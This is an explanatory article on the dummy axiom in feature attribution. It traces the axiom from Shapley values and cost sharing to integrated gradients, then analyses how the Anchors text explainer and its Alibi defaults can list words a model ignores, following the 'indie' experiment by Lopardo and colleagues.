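# The Dummy Axiom for Feature Attribution: Can Sampling-Based Explainers List Features the Model Ignores?

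## Ignored features and explainers that sample

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by assigning credit to parts of the input, called features. A feature might be a word in a document or a column in a table of patient records. The dummy axiom, one of the basic requirements for feature attribution, is that an explanation should give no credit to a feature that makes no difference to what the model computes. Some widely used explanation methods break this rule, and researchers disagree about why and how much it matters.

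The simplest setting is a text classifier, a model that takes a document and returns a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review. Most classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a cut-off. An explainer takes the model and one input and reports which features account for the output.

Some explainers give every feature a number, so that "great" might get +0.6, "slow" −0.3 and "the" 0. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call such methods additive because the numbers sum to the model's output or close to it. Their own method, SHAP, and the slightly older LIME are both additive. Other explainers return a short list of features without numbers. Anchors, the best-known example for text, highlights a few words that are enough, with high probability, to keep the prediction unchanged.

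Many explainers of both forms work by sampling. They make many randomly altered copies of the input, run the model on each and summarise how the outputs changed. According to *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), the default text version of Anchors replaces each word outside the candidate list with a placeholder for an unknown word, independently and with probability 1/2. LIME alters text in much the same way, except that it removes all occurrences of a chosen word together. It then fits a linear model to the results and reports the coefficients as scores.

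Sampling needs no access to the inside of the model, which is its main attraction, but the summary is based on a limited number of random copies. A word the model ignores may by chance remain more often in copies with one label than in copies with the other, and it will then appear to matter.

### The axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a formal definition. Write $f$ for the model, $N$ for the set of features and $x_{N\setminus i}$ for the values of all features except $i$. Feature $i$ is a dummy if

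$$f(x_i;\, x_{N\setminus i}) = f(x'_i;\, x_{N\setminus i})$$

for any two values $x_i$ and $x'_i$ and for every setting of the other features. An explainer satisfies the dummy axiom if dummy features always get a score of zero. For explainers that return a list, Lopardo and colleagues use the obvious counterpart: a word on which the model does not depend should not be on the list.

A feature is a dummy only if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or owns a house. Home ownership makes no difference for an applicant with a high income, but it is not a dummy feature because it decides the outcome for applicants who earn less. A single pair of inputs that differ only in feature $i$ and get different outputs therefore proves that $i$ is not a dummy. Proving that $i$ is a dummy requires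 either checking every combination of feature values or looking inside the model.

Violating the dummy axiom matters more in a list of features than in a set of scores. A score of 0.0001 for a dummy feature breaks the axiom, but it wouldn't trouble anyone reading the explanation. A list has no equivalent of a very small score, so an ignored word that gets onto it looks exactly like the words that decided the prediction.

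The axiom is weak on its own, since an explainer that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. Researchers therefore combine it with other requirements. The most important is completeness, called efficiency in game theory, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a baseline, a neutral reference input such as an all-black image.

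### The Shapley value

The axiom comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a sum that several players have earned together. Lloyd Shapley proposed a set of conditions for a reasonable division in 1953 and proved that only one rule meets them. That rule is now the Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the amount that a group of players $S$ can earn without the others. Player $i$ then receives

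$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The formula is easier to understand if we imagine the players arriving one at a time in a random order, with each credited for the change in earnings when they arrive. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders, and the fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

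To apply this to a model, treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. One must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest choice is to give absent features their baseline values. Take a model with three features whose output is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, so that it ignores feature 3. There are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 | Credit to feature 3 |
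|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result. For feature 1, the bracket is non-zero only when $S$ is {2}, with weight 1/6, or {2, 3}, with weight 2/6, and these weights add up to 1/2. For feature 3, every bracket is zero, so its attribution is zero whatever the weights. The dummy axiom therefore does not determine how to split credit between features 1 and 2. A method that used only the order 1, 2, 3 would give all the credit to feature 2 and would also satisfy the axiom.

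Going through every order is easy with three features, but ten features have more than 3.6 million orders, so practical methods often sample orders instead. Feature 3 still gets zero attribution if the explainer runs the model just before and just after adding it and holds everything else fixed, because the difference is zero in every sampled order. An explainer can therefore sample and still satisfy the axiom, depending on how it uses the samples.

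A dummy feature in machine learning corresponds to what game theorists often call a null player, one for whom $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)$ for every group $S$. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the null player axiom beside efficiency, symmetry and additivity. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, give the same definition but use the name "dummy player". Other authors use "dummy" for a broader class of players, who add to any group exactly what they would earn alone and should receive that amount.

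Shapley had no separate axiom for players who contribute nothing. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives his three conditions as symmetry, linearity and a condition about carriers. A carrier is a group of players such that nobody outside it adds anything to any coalition. The members of a carrier must together receive exactly what the carrier earns. If player $i$ contributes nothing, the full set of players and the full set without $i$ are both carriers. Both earn the same amount, so $i$ receives zero.

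### From shared costs to neural networks

Economists adopted the same mathematics to divide costs instead of earnings. In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) call the dummy property the "central equity postulate" of Shapley's theory. In their setting it means that if serving someone never costs anything, that person pays nothing, on the principle that people should not pay for costs they did not cause.

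Moulin and Vohra also describe a rival principle, under which equal demands should be charged equally even if they cost different amounts to serve. This principle is incompatible with the dummy axiom, but both are in common use. Post offices charge the same for rural and urban letters although the costs differ, but they charge more for international mail. Splitting a bill in proportion to each person's consumption also breaks the dummy axiom, because it ignores who caused which cost. Economists treated the axiom as one defensible idea of fairness among others.

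The dummy axiom does have strong consequences, though. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, studied methods that work along a path. Demands rise in steps from zero to their final level, and at each step the person whose demand has just risen pays the extra cost. In an earlier working paper, Friedman had shown that every additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom is a mixture of such path methods. Additive here means that the shares of two separate costs add up to the shares of the combined cost. Path methods satisfy the axiom because when the demand of a person who costs nothing goes up, there is no extra cost to pay.

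Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, carried this over to neural networks. The network replaces the cost function, the input values replace the demands, and the attributions replace the cost shares. They renamed the dummy axiom Sensitivity(b) and credited it to Friedman. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the network's gradients along it. A dummy feature's gradient is zero at every point, so its attribution is zero.

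They turned to axioms because they had found no reliable way to test explanations by experiment. When an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie with the model, the artificial inputs used in the test or the explainer. A dummy feature avoids part of this difficulty because its correct attribution is known in advance.

Sensitivity(a), the companion to Sensitivity(b), requires that a feature get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a small network whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so an explainer that reports plain gradients gives the feature a score of zero, even though only that feature can explain why the output is 1 instead of 0.

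The same network helps explain why the dummy axiom covers all inputs, not just those near the one being explained. A local version would give a score of 0 to any feature whose small changes have no effect. At $x = 2$ it would require a score of 0, while completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a score of 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, report that naive local versions of the axiom lead to contradictions. They also consider the usual axioms too restrictive.

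### Missingness

One of Lundberg and Lee's conditions for SHAP, missingness, resembles the dummy axiom but concerns features that are absent from the input. Suppose a classifier gives a large negative weight to "terrible", and a review does not contain the word. Missingness requires a score of zero for "terrible" in that review's explanation, even though the word is not a dummy. Missingness does not restrict the score of a word that the review does contain, even if the model ignores that word.

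Lundberg and Lee note that the six earlier methods they unify, including LIME, all satisfy missingness, but this does not imply that they satisfy the dummy axiom. In SHAP, the Shapley formula guarantees zero credit only to players that add nothing to $v$. A feature the model ignores adds nothing to $v$ when absent features are set to baseline values. But if the explainer fills in absent features by averaging over data in which features are correlated, an ignored feature can receive credit, as Sundararajan and Najmi show.

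### When a model does not depend on a feature

Sundararajan and Najmi paraphrase their definition by saying that the model does not reference the feature, which is convenient but not quite exact. A program that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$ references $x_2$, but its output does not depend on it. The definition concerns the relation between inputs and outputs, not the code or weights that produce it. Many authors make this a separate axiom, implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it first, before the dummy axiom.

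In practice, it is easier to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a feature with zero weight must be a dummy. Text classifiers often use TF-IDF, which represents each word in a document by its count $m_j$ times a factor $v_j$ that is larger for words that appear in few documents. A linear classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a weight $\lambda_j$, adds up the results and a constant $\lambda_0$, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. For this classifier, word $j$ is a dummy if $\lambda_j = 0$, because it drops out of the sum.

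That changes if the software also rescales each document to unit length. The number for word $j$ is then

$$\frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}},$$

and every word in the document appears in the denominator, including the words with zero weight. Take a document that consists of "great", with weight 1, and "indie", with weight 0, and let both factors $v_j$ be 1. With both words present, the value for "great" is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Without "indie" it is 1. If the constant is −0.8, the total goes from about −0.09 to 0.2, and the removal of a zero-weight word has turned a negative prediction into a positive one.

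Lopardo and colleagues note that this rescaling is the default in the Python library scikit-learn. They switched it off for their experiments, so the zero-weight word in some of their anchors was a true dummy. With the default settings, a zero-weight word could legitimately appear in an anchor, because rescaling lets it affect the model's prediction.

If the constant is zero, rescaling only divides the total by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. A zero-weight word then still affects the score but never the label, so it is a dummy only for the label. A test of the axiom therefore has to state which output the explanation is about.

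Exact dummies occur in ordinary models. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. They used Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement had nonzero weights. The other seven features, including age and sex, were dummies.

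### Near dummies in language models

Exact dummies are much rarer inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its attention layers take weighted averages of information from different positions in the text. The standard formula for the weights never gives exactly zero to a token (a word or piece of a word) that is available to the layer. Almost every token therefore has some effect on the score, though the effect may be far too small to matter.

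In systems built on such models, the exact dummies come mainly from the steps before the model. A program may cut off long documents (the original BERT models accept at most 512 tokens), strip out very common words such as "the" and "of", known as stop words, or load a table and pass on only some of the columns. These cases are useful for testing because the answer is certain, but a word beyond the cut-off is a dummy only as long as the explainer swaps words one for one. If the explainer deletes words, the rest of the text moves up, and words from beyond the cut-off can reach the model.

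For the tokens that a transformer does read, a graded version of the axiom is more useful: a feature with a very small effect should get a very small score. One can derive such a version from a condition that Taimeskhanov and Garreau use for other purposes. They call an explainer $\phi$ Lipschitz continuous if similar models get similar explanations, or more precisely if

$$\lVert \phi(x,f) - \phi(x,g)\rVert_2 \le L_x \,\lVert f-g\rVert_\infty$$

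for any two models $f$ and $g$. The right-hand side is the largest gap between their outputs on any input, times a constant $L_x$ that does not depend on the models.

Suppose changing feature $j$ never moves the output of $f$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $g$ be the same model with feature $j$ frozen at some fixed value. Then $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Feature $j$ is a dummy in $g$, so the dummy axiom gives it a score of zero in $g$. Its score in $f$ is therefore at most $L_x\varepsilon$ in absolute value. For Shapley values with a baseline, the bound is $\varepsilon$, because the score is an average of changes no larger than $\varepsilon$.

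Some explainers, such as plain gradients, satisfy the exact axiom but fail the graded one. Gradients give zero to every true dummy, but they can exaggerate features that hardly matter. If a feature enters the model only through the term $0.001\sin(1{,}000{,}000\,x)$, it can change the output by at most 0.002, yet its gradient at $x = 0$ is 1,000. Tests that use only exact dummies can't detect this problem.

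Lists are harder to grade because a word is either on the list or off it, so someone has to choose how small an effect must be for the word to stay off. If the explanation is about the label, the size of the effect on the score is an unreliable guide, because a tiny change can flip the label when the score is close to the cut-off. For an explainer such as Anchors, a better measure is how often changing only that word flips the label across the altered copies.

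## How Anchors builds an explanation, and the ignored word it listed

Anchors explains a prediction with a short rule: as long as certain words stay in the text, the model will almost always return the same label. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the example "This movie is not bad". The classifier labels it positive, and the anchor is the words "not" and "bad". The rule covers only similar sentences that contain both words. The three researchers had earlier developed LIME, and they saw this clear boundary as an improvement. If LIME gives "not" a positive score in this sentence, a reader may wrongly expect "not" to be positive in "not good" as well.

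Two numbers describe an anchor. Precision is the probability that the label stays the same when the anchor's words stay in place and the rest of the text changes at random. Write $x$ for the original text, $A$ for the anchor and $z$ for a randomly altered copy that still contains $A$. Then

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr\bigl(f(z) = f(x)\bigr).$$

Coverage measures how widely the rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the share of randomly altered copies that contain every word of the anchor, when any word can be replaced. Lopardo and colleagues count real documents instead. In their restaurant review example, the anchor "great", "not", "bad", "fine" has a precision of 0.97. Its coverage is 0.12 because 12% of the reviews contain all four words.

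High precision is easy to get on its own. An anchor that contains the whole text has a precision of exactly 1, since nothing is left to change, but it explains nothing. The method therefore needs a reason to prefer small anchors. In an earlier draft of the idea, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, looked for the shortest anchor that is precise enough:

$$\min_A |A| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{prec}(A) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

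with $\varepsilon$ usually set to 0.05. By 2018 they had replaced length with coverage:

$$\max_A \mathrm{cov}(A) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta,$$

with $\tau = 0.95$. The extra probability is there because the software can only estimate precision from samples, so it can only be confident, to the degree $1-\delta$, that an anchor is good enough. In practice the change matters less than it seems. Short anchors tend to have wide coverage, and Lopardo and colleagues report that the released software goes back to minimising length, because coverage is costly to compute and users often have no collection of documents to compute it from.

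Under either objective, an ignored word should not appear in an anchor, because removing it shortens the anchor and widens its coverage without changing its precision. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for exhaustive Anchors, an idealised version that checks every candidate anchor using its true precision. The released software has to estimate precision and can check only a small part of the candidates.

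### How the sampling works

Suppose the text is "great indie film, superb cast, lovely score". A linear classifier adds 1 point for each of the words "great", "superb" and "lovely", subtracts 0.5 from the total, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. The prediction is positive whenever at least one of the three words is present. The other four words, including "indie", are dummy features.

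To estimate the precision of the anchor "indie", the software makes copies of the text in which "indie" always stays and every other word has a 1/2 chance of becoming the placeholder "UNK". Four copies might look like this:

| Altered copy | Label |
|---|---|
| great indie UNK, UNK cast, UNK score | positive |
| UNK indie film, superb UNK, lovely UNK | positive |
| UNK indie UNK, UNK cast, UNK score | negative |
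| great indie film, UNK UNK, lovely score | positive |

Three of the four copies keep the positive label, so the estimated precision is 0.75. The true value is 0.875, because the prediction changes only if all three positive words disappear, which happens with probability 1/8. With only seven words, we can easily calculate the true values for other anchors too. Coverage here is the share of copies that contain the anchor when no word is protected.

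| Anchor | True precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (no words) | 0.875 | 1 |
| indie | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| great | 1 | 0.5 |
| indie, great | 1 | 0.25 |

Adding "indie" never changes the precision and always halves the coverage. The best anchor is "great", tied with "superb" and "lovely".

Anchors keeps or replaces each occurrence of a word independently, with probability 1/2, and this can make it omit a word that the model uses. Lopardo and colleagues tested a model that predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs five times, the chance that at least one occurrence is kept is $1 - 2^{-5}$, or about 0.97, so the anchor "good" is precise enough without "very". With four occurrences the chance is about 0.94, which is below the required 0.95, so the anchor has to include "very". In 100 runs of the released software on each version of the review, "very"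 mostly disappeared from the anchor when its count went from four to five. An anchor is therefore not a complete list of the words a model uses, nor is it meant to be. The dummy axiom concerns the opposite error, which is listing a word the model ignores.

The placeholder is a crude way to alter a text. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a more natural method, which swaps a word for a similar one of the same part of speech. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the original release does not include that option, although it can fill the gaps with words generated by the language model BERT. They tried BERT on 50 restaurant reviews and found it ten times slower, with longer anchors. BERT's replacements also depend on the surrounding text, so keeping "indie" in place can affect which other words appear in the copy, and those words can change the label. An ignored word could therefore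 change an anchor's precision, which cannot happen when words are independently replaced with "UNK".

### How the search works

A text of $b$ words has $2^b - 1$ possible anchors. The restaurant reviews that Lopardo and colleagues used average 11 words, which gives about 2,000 anchors. Their Yelp reviews average 133 words, which gives more than $10^{40}$. The software therefore starts with an empty anchor and adds one word at a time.

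The clearest public account of the procedure is the source code of Alibi, an open-source library from Seldon that builds on Ribeiro's original code. The numbers below are for Alibi's default text settings.

The search first tests the empty anchor, which keeps no words fixed. If the prediction hardly ever changes whichever words the sampling replaces, no particular words are needed to preserve it, and the right explanation is an empty list. The software makes 100 altered copies, counts how many keep the label, and calculates a lower bound on the true precision. It returns the empty anchor only if this bound is above 0.95, which requires at least 99 of the 100 copies to keep the label. In the example, about 87 or 88 copies will keep it, so the empty anchor fails.

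Next, the software proposes every single-word anchor and reuses the first 100 copies to make an initial estimate for each. About half of those copies happen to contain "great", so the software uses them for the anchor "great". It does the same for "indie" and every other word, so each candidate starts with roughly 50 copies, many of them shared with other candidates.

The software then has to find the most precise candidate without running the model too often. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machine that pays out most often with as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate anchor is a machine, each altered copy is a pull, and an unchanged label is a payout. They use KL-LUCB, a procedure Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. LUCB stands for lower and upper confidence bounds, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler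 divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are.

Suppose a candidate has kept the label in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ copies. The procedure treats a value $q$ as a plausible true precision if

$$n\left[\hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{q} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right] \le \beta.$$

The lowest and highest plausible values are the candidate's two bounds. The number $\beta$ grows with the number of candidates and rounds, since more comparisons mean more chances of an error. For the seven candidates in the example, $\beta$ starts at about 12.6.

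In each round, the procedure compares the current leader with its rival, the other candidate with the highest upper bound. If the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by more than a set tolerance, the software makes another 100 copies for each of the two. Otherwise it stops and picks the leader. Suppose "great" leads after 50 copies with no changed labels. Its lower bound is $e^{-12.6/50}$, or about 0.78. "Superb" has had no changed labels either, so its upper bound is 1. The gap of 0.22 is larger than the default tolerance of 0.15, so sampling continues. Another 100 copies with no changed labels raise the lower bound of "great" to about 0.91, which brings the gap within the tolerance.

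The software accepts the winner only if its estimated precision is at least 0.95 and its lower bound is above 0.90. This test is looser than the one in the 2018 paper, which requires the lower bound itself to exceed 0.95. The software also uses a much smaller $\beta$ for this step, about 2.3, so an estimate of exactly 0.95 passes once it is based on about 140 copies. If the estimate is at least 0.95 but the lower bound is still too low, the software keeps sampling until it can accept or reject the winner.

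If a candidate passes, the search ends and the user sees it as the anchor. If it fails, the software extends it by one word in every possible way and runs the same selection again. If the user has capped the anchor's length and no candidate passes within that limit, the software returns the most precise candidate it found, with a warning.

### Where an ignored word can enter

KL-LUCB guarantees only that, with high probability, the true precision of the chosen candidate is at most 0.15 below that of the best candidate. In the example, "indie" has a precision of 0.875 and "great" has a precision of 1. The difference is 0.125, so the guarantee would allow the software to choose "indie".

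If that happened, "indie" would almost certainly fail the acceptance test and become the base for the next round. The software would then add "great", find that the pair has a precision of 1, and return "indie, great". It wouldn't check whether "great" alone was enough, because the search never removes a word it has added.

This particular mistake is very unlikely. The software ranks candidates by their estimates, and the label never changes when "great" is kept, so "indie" would need well over 100 copies without a changed label to tie. An ignored word is more likely to be listed when no word in the text makes much difference. Suppose two candidates in a ten-word review both have a true precision of about 0.8. The procedure needs roughly 900 copies of each before their bounds are close enough to stop, and even then each estimate will typically be off by about one percentage point. If the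 best available word improves the precision by less than that, an ignored word has a fair chance of getting a higher estimate, and a long text contains many ignored words.

An ignored word can also be listed when a prediction is very confident, because Alibi applies a stricter test to the empty anchor than to all others. Suppose the label stays the same in 96% of copies even when no word is protected. The empty anchor meets the stated requirement of 0.95, but it will fail the test about nine times out of ten, because passing requires at least 99 unchanged labels in 100, which is rare at that rate. The software then has to return at least one word. An anchor made of one ignored word also has a precision of 0.96, which is enough to pass the looser test. Whether the user sees that word then depends only on how it ranks against the others.

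Ribeiro and colleagues describe a poor choice in the one-anchor version of the search as "irreversible", and for all the experiments in their 2018 paper they used a beam search, which carried ten candidates from round to round instead of one. If "indie" gets into the beam, "great" will probably be there too, and the search can still return "great" alone. A wider beam makes it more likely that a cleaner anchor survives, but the search still doesn't remove words from the candidates it keeps.

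### The default settings

Alibi's defaults for text differ from the settings in the 2018 paper. The reference page Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text* lists them as follows:

| Setting | Alibi, text | 2018 paper | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | The precision an anchor must reach. A higher value gives longer anchors and takes more time. |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.05 | The accepted risk of error, both in choosing between candidates and in the final test. |
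| Tolerance (`tau`) | 0.15 | 0.1 | How far the chosen candidate may fall short of the best one. |
| Beam width | 1 | 10 | How many candidates go on to the next round. |
| Batch size | 100 | 1 | How many new copies of a candidate the software makes at a time. |
| Stop at first anchor | yes | no | Whether the search ends at the first anchor that passes or goes on looking for wider coverage. |

Every difference except the batch size makes the search faster and less careful. With a beam width of 1 and a stop at the first success, coverage no longer affects which anchor the user gets, and the software only reports it. According to Seldon's documentation, a wider beam can keep the search from getting stuck on a second-rate anchor but requires more computation.

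These defaults have been stable. Alibi version 0.6.1 already had a threshold of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.15, and the reference pages from April 2024 and January 2026 give identical values for every setting in the table. The original code has also changed little. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to its repository to July 2022, and the package directory DepScope still lists version 0.0.2.0 of *anchor-exp*, from September 2020, as the current release. A weakness that researchers found in the original package in 2023 is therefore likely still present in the version people install today.

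Alibi also fixes the seed of its random number generator at 0 by default, so running the same script twice gives the same altered copies and the same anchor. This makes results reproducible, but it hides how much the anchor depends on chance, which a user can see only by changing the seed and running the explainer again.

### A faster version of the search

The most recent substantial change to the search is in *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which aims to make it faster. Anchors needs thousands of model runs for one explanation. *MAnchors* reports that Anchors took an average of 513 seconds per text on a sentiment task with Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

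While MAnchors explains a text in the ordinary way, it stores an intermediate anchor with a precision of about 0.8. When it later explains a similar text, it adapts the stored anchor's words to the new text and starts the search from there instead of from the empty anchor. For example, if the stored anchor is "best", from a review that calls a film the best ever, and the new text says that someone was "really nice today", the software would replace "best" with "nice", the closest word in the new text. It then tests the adapted anchor on a small number of altered copies and drops words that contribute little. Finally, it adds words in the usual way until the precision reaches 0.95.

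With Llama 3, this cut the average time to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. With Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAnchors was 4.6 times as fast as the original on one set of texts and 2.9 times as fast on another. For models that need less computation, such as random forests and an image classifier, it was only about 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. The average anchor for Llama 3 grew from 4.34 words to 5.39, while coverage fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored anchors that do not fit the new text well, so the search has to add more words to compensate.

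MAnchors can remove ignored words, but it can also introduce them. Unlike the ordinary search, it includes a step that removes words, but that step comes before the main search, and any word added later stays. The adaptation step can introduce an ignored word because it selects words for their similarity to a stored word, not for their effect on the model. The light sampling has to filter out such words before they become part of the base. Yu and colleagues measured precision, coverage and length, which don't show whether it does. The extra word per anchor could be one the model uses or one it ignores.

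### The "indie" experiment

Lopardo and colleagues showed that the problem occurs in software people use. They took a logistic model, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, and set the weight of the word "indie" to zero and the other weights to arbitrary values. They also switched off the rescaling of TF-IDF values, so "indie" was a true dummy. They ran the original Anchors package 100 times with its default options and counted how often it returned each anchor.

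Four of the ten most frequent anchors contained "indie". The ten anchors are different sets of words, and some came up far more often than others, so "indie" did not necessarily appear in 40% of the runs. Lopardo and colleagues describe the word's frequency as not high, though above zero.

The runs used the same model and settings, so their results differed because of the random copies and how the search used them. Someone who ran the explainer once might have received an anchor with or without "indie", and nothing in the output would have shown whether the anchor contained an ignored word. The reported precision would not have helped, because including an ignored word does not lower an anchor's precision. An anchor with "indie" can correctly show a precision above 0.95, since the rule "if these words are present, the prediction will almost always be positive" holds with or without that word.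 But a reader would naturally and wrongly conclude that "indie" helped to produce the prediction.

A single example with hand-picked weights is enough to prove that default Anchors violates the dummy axiom, but not to estimate how often this happens with trained models and ordinary texts. Lopardo and colleagues did not try to measure that, but they write that there is nothing special about their example and that others are easy to construct. This fits with how the search works, since a violation requires only a text in which an ignored word can, by chance, look as useful as the alternatives.

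They call the behaviour "slightly problematic" because the word misleads the user, and they suspect that the behaviour comes entirely from the search procedure.

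## The view that the search procedure is at fault

Lopardo and colleagues think "indie" appears because of the search. Exhaustive Anchors provably never lists an ignored word, so they conjecture that the behaviour is "entirely due to the optimization procedure". The proof holds apart from one gap. The conjecture is harder to defend, because exhaustive Anchors differs from the released software both in searching exhaustively and in making no sampling errors.

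### Exhaustive Anchors

Exhaustive Anchors starts with all anchors whose true precision is at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is 0.95 by default. It keeps the shortest of these, then the most precise of the shortest, and breaks any remaining ties at random. At least one anchor always qualifies, because the anchor that contains the whole text meets this threshold.

In the "great indie film" example, where any one of "great", "superb" and "lovely" is enough for a positive label, the seven words give 127 possible anchors. The 15 that contain none of the three positive words have a precision of 0.875 and fail. The other 112, including "indie, great", have a precision of 1. Exhaustive Anchors doesn't return "indie, great", because the shorter anchors "great", "superb" and "lovely" rank higher. These three tie, and it returns one of them.

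Proposition 4 in *A Sea of Words* makes this general: if the model does not depend on a word, exhaustive Anchors never selects an anchor that contains it. The proof is short. Suppose the selected anchor $A$ contains an ignored word $j$, and let $A'$ be the same anchor without $j$. In the altered copies for $A$, the word $j$ always stays. In the copies for $A'$, it may turn into the placeholder. Every other word has the same chance of staying in both cases, because the sampling treats each word independently. Since the model's output does not depend on $j$, the label survives equally often, so

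$$\mathrm{prec}(A') = \mathrm{prec}(A).$$

$A'$ therefore also meets the threshold. It is shorter than $A$, so exhaustive Anchors cannot have selected $A$.

The proof assumes independent sampling, so it does not cover replacement words that a language model chooses to fit the context. It also assumes a true dummy. Lopardo and colleagues write that their results carry over to TF-IDF values rescaled to unit length, but their proof for that case concerns the precision of linear classifiers. With rescaling, a zero-weight word can affect the label, so the two precisions need not be equal.

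The gap appears when $A$ consists of the ignored word alone. Then $A'$ is empty, and Lopardo and colleagues define an anchor as a non-empty set of words, so exhaustive Anchors cannot choose $A'$ over $A$. For example, if a classifier labels every text "positive", every anchor has a precision of 1, all single words tie for shortest, and exhaustive Anchors returns one of them at random, although the model ignores them all.

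The same gap can occur with less trivial models. Suppose a review contains "not", "bad" and four other words that matter to the model. The model answers "no" only if all four are present with exactly one of "not" and "bad". The full review has both, so the answer is "yes". With no word protected, the answer changes in 1 copy in 32, because the four words all survive with probability 1/16 and exactly one of the other two survives with probability 1/2. Protecting "not" or "bad" leaves the rate at 1/32, but protecting one of the four words raises it to 1/16, which puts precision below the threshold. The best single-word anchors are therefore "not", "bad" and every ignored word in the review, all with a precision of 0.969. If the review has six ignored words, exhaustive Anchors returns an ignored word three times out of four.

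A simple repair is to count the empty anchor as a candidate of length zero. The proof then covers every case, and the explanation in both examples is an empty list. Alibi tests the empty anchor first, but the way it does so causes a different problem.

### From true precision to estimates

True precision usually cannot be computed, so Lopardo and colleagues also define empirical Anchors. Like the exhaustive version, it checks every candidate and uses the same selection rule, but it estimates each candidate's precision from $n$ altered copies. Two of their propositions connect the versions.

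Proposition 3 says how good the estimates are. For a text of $b$ words, the probability that every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true precision is at least

$$1 - 2^{b+1}e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. For a single anchor, the estimate is off by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. There are fewer than $2^b$ anchors, and adding up their error probabilities gives the formula.

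Proposition 2 gives conditions under which empirical Anchors, with good estimates, selects the same anchor as exhaustive Anchors. With the default $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the anchor that exhaustive Anchors selects must have a true precision of at least 0.9875, and every other anchor of that length that meets the threshold must have a precision of at most 0.9625. If all estimates are then within some $\delta < 0.0125$ of the true precisions, empirical Anchors selects the same anchor, provided it raises its threshold from 0.95 to $0.95 + \delta$. Without the higher threshold, a shorter anchor with a true precision of 0.945 could get an estimate of 0.951 and be selected because it is shorter.

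Where these conditions hold, empirical Anchors is also protected against selecting words the model ignores. But many ordinary texts do not meet them. In the "great indie film" example, "great" has two other candidates alongside it with a precision of 1, well above 0.9625, so the proposition does not apply. That is harmless here because it makes little difference which of the three positive words the user sees, but the missing guarantee matters in other cases.

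Lopardo and colleagues also compared empirical and default Anchors experimentally. They used the Jaccard index to measure agreement, which divides the number of words two anchors share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical anchors score 1. "Great, superb" and "great, lovely" share one word out of three and score 0.33.

| Model | Restaurant reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
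| Simple rule that checks for given words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Logistic model | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Perceptron (another linear classifier) | 0.87 | 0.68 |

They conclude that the two versions give quite similar output and attribute the lower Yelp scores to longer texts, which make Anchors less stable. The table is weak evidence either way on the question of ignored words. The two versions can disagree because one lists "superb" and the other "lovely", and they can agree on an anchor that contains an ignored word. The high scores also fit poorly with the conjecture. If the search rarely changes the anchor, it can be responsible for ignored words only in the small share of cases where the two versions differ. This is possible, since "indie" was not chosen often.

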